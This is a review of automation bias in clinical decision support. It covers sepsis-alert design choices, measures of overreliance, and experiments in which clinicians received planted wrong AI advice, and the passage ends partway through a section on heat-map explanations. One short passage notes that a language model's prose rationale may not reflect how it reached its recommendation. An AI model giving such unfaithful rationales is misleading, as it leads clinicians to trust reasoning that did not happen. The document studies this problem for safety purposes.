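# Automation bias in clinical decision support and the role of clinicians in designing its criteria

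## How decision support reaches an output, and how automation bias is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, such as an alert, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review with a focus on healthcare, reported that most research showed better overall performance with decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. One source of those errors is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary information, including one's own correct judgement. For example, a doctor who has the right diagnosis may change her mind after reading a wrong suggestion.

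The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency, describes a shift in clinicians' work from making decisions to reviewing the outputs of AI tools, with the clinician as the final filter. This depends on clinicians reviewing well, which they do not always do, and they often have little insight into how a tool reached its conclusion. Some of what they cannot see is technical, but much of it is ordinary decisions about what to predict, from which data and for which patients. Clinicians could take part in those decisions, and those who did would plausibly be quicker to notice a bad output, though few researchers have tested this directly.

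### Rules, trained models and language models

Hand-written rules are the oldest kind of decision support. For example, a pharmacist and a programmer might write a rule that shows a warning whenever a doctor orders certain antibiotics for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin. Anyone with access to the rule can see why the warning appeared.

To build a trained model, developers collect past patient records or images, attach to each one the outcome they want to predict, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The resulting model has no written rule to read. The recorded outcome, called the label, is often a stand-in for what clinicians care about, because hospitals record some things carefully, such as bills and prescriptions, and others hardly at all.

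Developers train a large language model on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. A clinician types a question, or the hospital's software passes along notes from the record, and the model answers in prose. There may be no label for a particular disease and no alert threshold, so the comparable choices concern the training text, the standing instructions and the parts of the record that the software supplies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

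Real products mix these kinds. A trained model may produce a score while a hand-written rule determines whether anyone is notified, as in the following case.

### One sepsis alert, from record to screen

Sepsis is dangerous organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. The patient and system in this example are invented, but the example illustrates choices that developers of sepsis alerts face. A 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Her temperature is 38.1 °C, her pulse is 112, and her creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, has risen from 0.6 to 1.0 milligrams per decilitre. A nurse enters the latest values, and a few minutes later a banner warning of a high risk of sepsis appears on the doctor's screen.

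Long before that, the developers had to choose a label, something in the record to stand for sepsis, because no single test settles whether a past patient had it. They could use the diagnosis for which the hospital billed. They could also require a blood culture, several days of antibiotics and a worsening organ measurement close together in time, or pay physicians to read charts. If they used the billing diagnosis, which is cheap to collect, their model would estimate how likely a patient is to leave hospital with a sepsis bill. Being billed for sepsis overlaps with having it, but also depends on how doctors write their notes.

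Hospitals record diagnoses, procedures and drugs as standard codes, often for billing, and developers reuse these codes. Someone has to decide which codes count as sepsis, including whether to count pneumonia with kidney failure when nobody wrote the word sepsis. Each code added to the list turns some past patients from negative examples into positive ones. Audits have documented errors in real systems caused by choices of label and code.

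Input variables are the patient characteristics that a model uses to reach its output. Pulse, temperature and creatinine are natural candidates for a sepsis model. Antibiotic orders may predict sepsis well, but a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses these orders will tend to raise alarms about patients who are already being treated.

Whether the woman's measurements look alarming or routine also depends on what they are compared with. A comparison variable is a characteristic that developers use to decide which patients, reference values or groups to compare a patient with. The woman's creatinine of 1.0 is within a typical laboratory's normal range, but it is two-thirds higher than her own value before the operation. Her pulse is high for a hospital inpatient but may be unremarkable for someone two days after bowel surgery.

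The model gives her a score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which triggers an alert because the hospital has set the threshold at 0.60. With a threshold of 0.70, no alert would have appeared. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but interrupts doctors with more false alarms, so someone had to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional case caught.

The label, codes, input variables, comparison variables and alert threshold make up the system's criteria. The doctor sees the banner and may also see an explanation, meaning information about how the model reached its output, such as a list of influential inputs. That list might include the pulse and the creatinine, but it would not show that the model predicts a bill.

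### Commission, omission and reliance

If the woman has only normal inflammation after surgery and the doctor starts antibiotics because of the banner, the doctor makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the system. If the threshold is instead 0.70 and the woman does have sepsis, no banner appears. The doctor, who might otherwise have looked into the fever and pulse of 112, moves on to the next patient. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

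Both errors also occur outside sepsis care. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied them in prescribing software, where a false warning can lead a doctor to cancel a safe drug and a missing warning can leave a dangerous combination unnoticed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, anticipates both errors from the use of these models. Its example of a commission error is starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

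Another set of terms also covers cases where the advice is right. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish all three from trust. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behavior that an observer can record. A doctor may distrust a system and still follow it because she has to, or think highly of a system mainly because it tends to agree with her. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not measure automation bias, and neither does a measure of confidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians grew more confident with a conversational AI even in cases where a correct answer became an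 incorrect one.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and much of the theory still comes from there. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied it with NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft with gauges and a map. About half of them also had an automated monitoring aid. Skitka told those students that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses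 against 84.

The simplest explanation of automation bias is that people check less when a machine is checking for them. Skitka distinguished two versions: people may never look for contrary information, or they may see it and discount it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found some support for the idea that looking matters. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But the researchers found this pattern post hoc, and when they imposed accountability as part of the experiment, performance did not change significantly. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so it is risky to rely on what people later say about whether they checked.

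Checking the output also takes more effort in some tasks than in others. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where verifying the output was complex. An older view held that the bias arises when people juggle several tasks. People also tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when the systems rarely fail, which AHRQ calls automation complacency. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians reportedly stop searching for confirmation most readily when the system classifies a case as normal, which would make omission errors particularly hard to catch.

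Anchoring is a different mechanism. People who see a figure before they make a judgement tend to finish too close to it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for this in 28 pathology professionals, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. A standard measure for such data is the weight of advice:

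weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the advice is 20% and her final answer is 30%, the weight of the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. In a related statistical model, the AI estimate counted for nearly as much as the participants' own first estimates. This can be reasonable, since a sensible person moves towards good advice, and Rosbach and colleagues cite work that puts the rational weight of independent advice at about one half. The better evidence for anchoring is that participants still moved towards the advice, though less, when it was poor.

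Skitka's students followed an automated aid into errors even though, on average, they underrated it, estimating that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. This fits badly with perhaps the most intuitive explanation of automation bias, that people follow a system because they believe it is more reliable than it is. Her correlations do not settle the question. In her table, students who estimated more failures made fewer errors, as this explanation predicts, but she reports the opposite in her written summary of the same results. Trust may matter only relative to self-confidence, a trade-off that Rosbach and colleagues trace to Lee and Moray in 1992. On that view, a clinician can judge a system's reliability correctly and still defer too much because she has less confidence in her own judgement.

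### Judgement before and after advice

To count the errors that advice causes, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without it. They usually ask her to judge a case, show her the advice, and then let her keep or change her answer. The researchers already know the correct answer and which advice is wrong. Goddard's 2014 prescribing experiment, which Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) summarises, used this method with 20 hypothetical patients. Raees and Papangelis found the same order of steps in 20 of their 22 experiments, but 20 of the 22 used lay participants, so the method's popularity is weak evidence about doctors.

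The design requires clinicians to give their own answer first, so they have to examine the case, which they may not do in practice. It therefore probably captures changes of mind better than failures to look. The results also contain some noise, because a person may judge the same image differently the second time even without advice, especially after a gap as long as the two weeks in the pathology experiment. A comparison group without advice would show how often that happens. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

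### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a clinician judges 100 cases. She is right in 80 on her own, and the system is right in 90. Its advice corrects 12 of her errors. In the 10 cases the system gets wrong, she was right in 7 before seeing its advice, but she abandons 4 of those answers. If she never changes an answer the system agrees with, she ends up right in 88 cases (80 + 12 − 4).

| Her first answer | Advice | Her final answer | Cases | What happened |
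|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 73 | She and the system agreed |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | The advice corrected her |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | She kept a correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | New error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Error with or without advice |

She started with 80 correct answers, gained 12 and lost 4, so her final accuracy is 88. A hospital that looks only at accuracy would see an improvement of eight points but not the four new errors. Simply telling her to defer less would not help. If she had accepted every piece of advice, she would have been right in 90 cases, two more than she managed, but with 7 new errors. If she had been able to tell good advice from bad every time, she would have been right in 97.

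The size of her automation bias depends on which cases are counted. Her 4 new errors are 4% of all 100 cases and 40% of the 10 cases with wrong advice. But she had a correct answer to lose in only 7 cases, because in the other 93 either the advice was right or she was already wrong. She gave up 4 of those 7 correct answers, which is 57%. Counting every wrong final answer after wrong advice gives 70%, because it includes the 3 cases she would have missed anyway. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, about 10 used an approach that treats an error shared by the person and the advice as overreliance, as the 70% figure does. Another 10 used one that excludes shared errors and, when the advice was wrong, looks only at cases the person first had right, as the 57% figure does.

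The percentage of all cases also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the system errs in 20 cases instead of 10, and the clinician is right at first in 14 of them. If she is as likely as before to switch to the wrong advice, she now makes 8 new errors. Her rate among the cases at risk is still 57%, but her rate among all cases has doubled to 8%. An experimenter who includes more wrong advice will therefore report more automation bias on this measure.

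This is why published rates are not directly comparable. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of about 7%, which is 38 new errors out of all 560 readings with AI support; the rate among at-risk readings alone must be higher. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and gives the drop in radiologists' accuracy on only the images where the suggestion was wrong. The two figures make pathologists look far harder to mislead than radiologists, at least partly because they have different denominators.

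## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

The systematic review by Goddard and colleagues covered 74 studies. It estimated that clinicians given wrong advice by decision support were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians without decision support. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone would get 20 of every 100 such cases wrong, those given the wrong advice would get about 25 wrong. The estimate pools only four studies, so it is less certain than the size of the review suggests.

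Several later experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice instead of with no advice, which tends to produce larger estimates of the effect of wrong advice. Suppose clinicians diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Comparing only the two kinds of advice gives a gap of 25 points, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 10 points, and the other 15 are the benefit of correct advice.

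### Wrong suggestions on medical images

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so than radiologists. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, and then gave a final diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were inaccurate. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

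Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Participants saw the advice before they had formed a view, so the results could reflect failures to look as well as changes of mind. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy on two X-rays where the abnormality was in a place that readers often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

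Gaube and colleagues called physicians susceptible if they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. By this definition, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were susceptible, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians resisted the wrong advice every time. These figures are weak evidence that susceptibility is a stable trait, because each participant saw only two cases with wrong advice. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each of those cases right, about 25% would miss both and 25% would get both right, close to the 28% observed for each. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted susceptibility.

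Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 27 radiologists, who assigned mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, for 40 of the mammograms, and 12 of these suggestions were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists read about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. They did not read the same images without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have misread anyway.

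*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging simulation with residents, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. The count therefore includes any mistakes the residents would have made without the AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the missing comparison with unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. When the AI marked a normal variant as an aneurysm, readers rated an aneurysm as significantly more likely than they did without AI. The experiment is small, but the loss of correct advice cannot explain this effect.

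### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written patient cases). They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 physicians and left all six unchanged for the other 22.

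Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Participants with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, against 73.3% for those who received the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the other group, a similar gap.

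These averages understate the difference on the misleading cases, because the group that received errors still had sound advice on half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on that half, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the three cases with errors. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger than the group average.

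Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. On this view, a physician who found the same errors in a textbook, or heard them from a senior colleague, might have done just as badly. The trial would then show, unsurprisingly, that misinformation harms diagnosis, but nothing about automation in particular.

The comparison between human and AI labels in Gaube and colleagues tests this objection fairly directly and mostly supports it. Physicians did about equally badly with wrong advice whether they thought it came from a machine or a radiologist. But the researchers changed only the label, so the study could not show the effect of a language model's fluency, or of its answering any question at any time. The lack of a significant difference also does not rule out a modest one.

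The objection is harder to answer from Qazi's own data because the control group received correct AI advice. The two groups differed only in whether the advice was sound, so comparing them cannot isolate an effect specific to machines or show that the physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT. The errors did no net harm if the physicians would have scored 73% alone, since the whole gap would then reflect the help that the control group received, but the whole gap is harm if they would have scored 85% alone. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need a group with no advice. To answer Zwaan and her co-authors, they would also need a group that received the same errors from a human source.

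The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that physicians defer to machines in particular, but it matters less for a hospital deciding whether to install a system. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after first looking at the case, whereas software can show its answer before they look. It can also do this for every patient. A doctor who is swayed as easily by colleagues as by software may still make many more errors because of the software, since it gives her advice more often.

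### Failing to learn from patients' outcomes

In practice, a clinician may see her patients' outcomes and discover over time that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw this classification, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

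The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 51 for the others, so they overestimated the drug mainly in the group they had treated more often, as the AI had in effect advised.

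At these average rates, a physician left only about 3 of the 30 supposedly sensitive patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover on their own. She also saw about 19 recoveries in that group and 14 in the other. Someone who only counted recoveries would conclude that the classification was right, but the difference arose because she had given an effective drug to more of the supposedly sensitive patients.

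In the second experiment, the drug did nothing. Seventy percent of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. Vinas and colleagues chose a high natural recovery rate because people more readily believe in useless treatments when most patients get better anyway. The harm in this experiment was that patients received a drug that did not work, whereas in the first, patients with the wrong label missed out on one that did.

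The physicians reasonably deferred to the classification at first, since they had no other information about the patients and no reason to think it was wrong. Their mistake was not revising that judgment. No group received the same labels from a human, and no group worked without labels, so the experiments cannot show that AI caused the failure. In an earlier study, the same team found the same pattern among anonymous internet users without explicitly describing the classification as AI-based. This fits the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the participants in the two studies were too different for a clean comparison. Vinas and colleagues also suggest that physicians would have given more weight to the outcomes if the instructions had called the system experimental.

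### Errors from a real model and in a simulated ward

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Rosbach and colleagues instead used a working AI model in their pathology experiment, which found an automation bias rate of about 7%. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate of the tumour cell percentage as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum needed for one type of DNA sequencing.

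The AI misled participants in 38 readings and moved them to the correct side of the threshold in 29 others. The 7% rate is within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues attribute to earlier medical studies reviewed by Goddard and colleagues.

Yet the AI also made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. Both results are possible because the size of an estimate's error doesn't determine which side of the threshold it falls on. If the true figure is 80%, moving an estimate from 60% to 75% cuts the error by 15 points but doesn't change the decision about sequencing. If the true figure is 27%, moving an estimate from 30% to 24% leaves the error at 3 points but puts the estimate on the wrong side. A hospital that evaluated this model by its average error would have approved of its effect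 on pathologists, even though it misled them more often than it helped in the cases where they followed it across the threshold.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tried to make the setting more realistic in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They placed 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation that the researchers had written. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, such as a large increase in the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. After revising their doses, the physicians said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry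 it out.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues also report 92% for the unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases in which the physician would not have stopped the dose and had asked for a senior opinion. A senior doctor would probably have caught the error in those cases, but nobody in the experiment did. It is hard to say whether stopping 29% of the safe recommendations was underreliance, because the best doses in sepsis are unknown and the physicians' own initial prescriptions varied widely.

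These physicians resisted wrong advice far better than the clinicians in the imaging experiments, probably for several reasons. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the rate at which physicians stopped them. The physicians also knew that the system had not been tested prospectively on patients, and they had examined each patient and committed to a dose before seeing its advice. After every recommendation, someone asked them whether they would stop it, which would be unlikely to happen on a real ward.

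A recommendation could still influence physicians who would have stopped it, and a count of rejected recommendations would not show this. Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of all trials. Unsafe advice shifted their fluid doses half as much as safe advice did, but it shifted their vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. As a proportion of the gap between their first choice and the advice, their shift towards unsafe advice was not significantly smaller than their shift towards safe advice.

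Eye tracking of 19 of the physicians showed that they looked more at the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe, but no more at the explanations on it. They did not recheck the monitor, the chart or the patient any more than after safe advice. They seem to have recognised a bad dose mainly from what they already knew, which would work less well for a subtle error. The researcher playing the nurse also tried to persuade each physician to change their decision about one of the unsafe recommendations. Only two did, both of them junior.

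### Clinicians who ignored good advice, and clinicians who benefited

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found that overreliance was a minor problem among dermatologists. The 223 participants rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers told them that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and it was wrong on five of the images.

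When dermatologists were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). They switched to a wrong answer in the other 82, which made up 14.4% of those cases and 1.5% of all readings. The 1.5% is the figure to compare with the 7% among pathologists, although the pathologists' AI was wrong more often. In another 1,384 cases, the dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, but they accepted the correction in only 139 (10%).

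The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. Always following the AI would have given them the right answer on 19 of 24 images, or 79%. They lost much more accuracy by failing to accept 1,245 of the AI's corrections than by adopting 82 of its errors. The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because Küper and colleagues counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. Some apparent refusals may therefore have come from undecided dermatologists who moved partway towards the advice.

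*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a randomized trial that found something similar with a language model. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently failed to use much of what it could offer. Researchers who had only ever given physicians wrong advice might have recommended more skepticism, which would have made this problem worse.

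In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that physicians were more willing to change their answers. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest symptoms. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. They answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, using any reference source except a language model. They then saw or requested advice from GPT-4 and could revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

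Much of this gain came from the triage question. Only 12% of physicians initially gave the answer the researchers considered correct, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Most chose an urgent stress test within two to three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department, and many physicians changed their answers. But the study had no group that revised its answers without GPT-4, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering the question.

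The experiment also cannot show whether these physicians could tell good advice from bad, because the advice was mostly good. When Goh and colleagues entered the same case into versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. If physicians had received that advice, the same openness that helped them in the experiment could have reinforced their wrong answer.

### Experience, time pressure and stated trust

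Less experienced clinicians are usually easier to mislead. The table compares the least and most experienced groups in three of the experiments. In the intensive care experiment, the groups are physicians with less than five years of experience in the specialty and those with five years or more.

| Task | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Images read correctly despite a wrong suggestion | 20% | 46% |
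| Brain aneurysms | Readings rated unremarkable, without AI and then with a false AI finding | 63%, then 23% | 63%, then 63% |
| Intensive care | Unsafe recommendations stopped | 79% | 83% |

The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The readers most experienced with brain scans were not swayed, but that experiment had only nine readers in total. In intensive care, the difference between junior and senior physicians was not statistically significant. Juniors there also asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. Once the researchers counted these requests, juniors had stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. A hospital could lose this protection if it gave a system to junior doctors on a night shift with nobody to call.

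Resisting wrong advice is only useful if clinicians still accept correct advice, and experience may not help them do so. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI whether it was wrong or right, and their accuracy improved no more than that of participants with five years of experience or less. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists gave less weight to the AI's estimates overall. These results suggest that experience makes clinicians more attached to their own judgement, which helps when that judgement is good, but they don't show that experience makes clinicians better at telling when a system has failed.

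Only the pathology experiment isolated the effect of time pressure. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The number of harmful switches was the same with and without it, at 19 out of 280 readings. But the final estimates in those cases missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Participants also moved further towards the AI's estimates overall when under time pressure. Their weight of advice, calculated so that it always lies between 0 and 1, averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

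With only 19 harmful switches in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in their number. A countdown is also a poor imitation of clinical time pressure, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, because pathologists usually hurry when they have too many cases, and they may then be tired as well as rushed. Outside medicine, some earlier studies found that people rely more on automation when time is short, while others found that they rely on it less.

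Clinicians' stated opinions of AI poorly predict whether they will follow its wrong advice. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but it affected their diagnoses no less. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their views of the classification's reliability significantly affected how they treated patients, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

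In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust and behavior for each recommendation. Each of the 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. On average, they trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale. They still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, even though they learned after each case whether the advice had been right and gained or lost points accordingly. Clinicians can evidently doubt a recommendation and still accept it, perhaps because they have no better answer of their own.

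The dermatologists are a partial exception. Those who reported more trust in the AI relied on it more, although trust explained only about 6% of the variation in reliance. They also accepted more of its advice, both correct and wrong. If a hospital used training or better design to raise its clinicians' trust, it could therefore expect them to ignore fewer corrections and adopt more errors. The effect on accuracy would depend on how often the system was right.

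### From vignettes to patients

Researchers plant many errors because they need enough of them to analyse. Wrong advice made up a quarter of the cases in the chest X-ray experiment, 30% in mammography, half in the group that received errors in Qazi's trial, and just over half in the experiment with nurses. A clinician who notices several absurd suggestions in an hour has good reason to become suspicious. In practice, a system may be right hundreds of times before it fails, and Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. These experiments may therefore underestimate how often clinicians accept a given error in routine use, where errors are probably rarer.

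The results also depend on which errors the researchers choose. Most of the intensive care physicians stopped a dangerous dose, while many radiologists missed an abnormality hidden behind the heart. That difference may have more to do with the errors than with the physicians. Researchers have no typical error to test, so an experiment can show that clinicians accept some wrong advice, but not how often they do so in general.

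Omission errors are harder to study in this way. A vignette presents a patient and asks for a decision, whereas a doctor on a ward may never look at a patient the system failed to flag. Image-reading experiments come closer to ward conditions, because a reader can overlook one abnormality on a scan while examining another. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

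These experiments do not measure harm to patients. In practice, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis can order another test, notice that the treatment is not working or hear from a pharmacist that something looks odd. But doctors at work also have other patients waiting, and may be less careful than people who know that researchers are watching. It is not clear whether the extra chances to catch a mistake outweigh these pressures. Festor and colleagues included a nurse and the option of senior help, but asked for only one decision per patient, so participants could not correct a mistake later.

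When researchers plant errors by replacing correct diagnoses with wrong ones, knowing how the system was built also would not help a clinician predict which cases are affected. A real system's errors often follow a pattern. Rosbach and colleagues trained their model on images from a single breast cancer dataset and tested participants on images from that dataset and others, including one of colorectal cancer. They attribute the model's errors to this kind of mismatch. A pathologist who knew where the training images came from would have had a specific reason to check the AI's estimates on colorectal tissue, but the experiment did not test whether that knowledge would have helped.

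## Experiments on explanations

In experiments, explanations shown alongside an output have often helped people use correct advice. There is much less evidence that explanations help people recognise wrong advice, and in one experiment they made it more persuasive.

### What the clinician sees

For X-rays and scans, a common explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions that contributed most to the model's output. Software makes one by working backwards from the model's score to calculate how much each region affected it. A clinician might see a bright patch over the lower left lung next to the words "pneumonia, 84%". The patch doesn't show what in that region the model responded to, which may have been fluid, an old scar or a wire lying on the patient's chest.

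For models that use vital signs and laboratory results, the explanation is often a list of influential inputs, showing how much each one raised or lowered the score. A simple way to calculate these amounts is to replace one of the patient's values with a typical value and run the model again. If the sepsis score of the woman on the surgical ward falls from 0.64 to 0.50 when a typical pulse replaces hers, the list shows that her pulse added 0.14. The result can depend on which other values the software has already replaced, so some methods repeat the calculation for many combinations and average the results.

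Software can also show similar past cases. It converts each patient's record or image into a list of numbers, finds the past patients whose numbers are closest to the new patient's, and displays them with their recorded outcomes. The doctor might see five earlier patients, four of them with recorded sepsis. These patients are a fair comparison only if the software matches on relevant factors, such as recent surgery.

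A language model can write a rationale for its recommendation in ordinary prose. It generates the rationale as it does any other text, so the rationale might not describe the calculation that led to the recommendation, even though it reads as if it does.

### The hope that clinicians will spot faulty reasoning

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* illustrates the case for explanations with the example of a doctor deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model that estimates each patient's risk of dying has learned from past records that asthma lowers the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often, but only because doctors had sent them to intensive care for more aggressive treatment. A hospital that relied on the model might send such patients home without the treatment that had protected them.

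A doctor who saw only a low risk score would have no particular reason to object. If the software also listed asthma as a reason for the low score, she could recognise the mistake from what she knew about asthma. US regulators have asked developers to make a model's logic visible partly so that clinicians can review it this way.

The flaw in the asthma example is unusually easy to spot from an explanation, because it involves a single input and contradicts something every doctor knows. A list of inputs would not reveal a badly chosen label, such as the sepsis bill.

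### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this hope by building models with flaws that a heat map would expose. The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone, a total of 457. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the total as 572.

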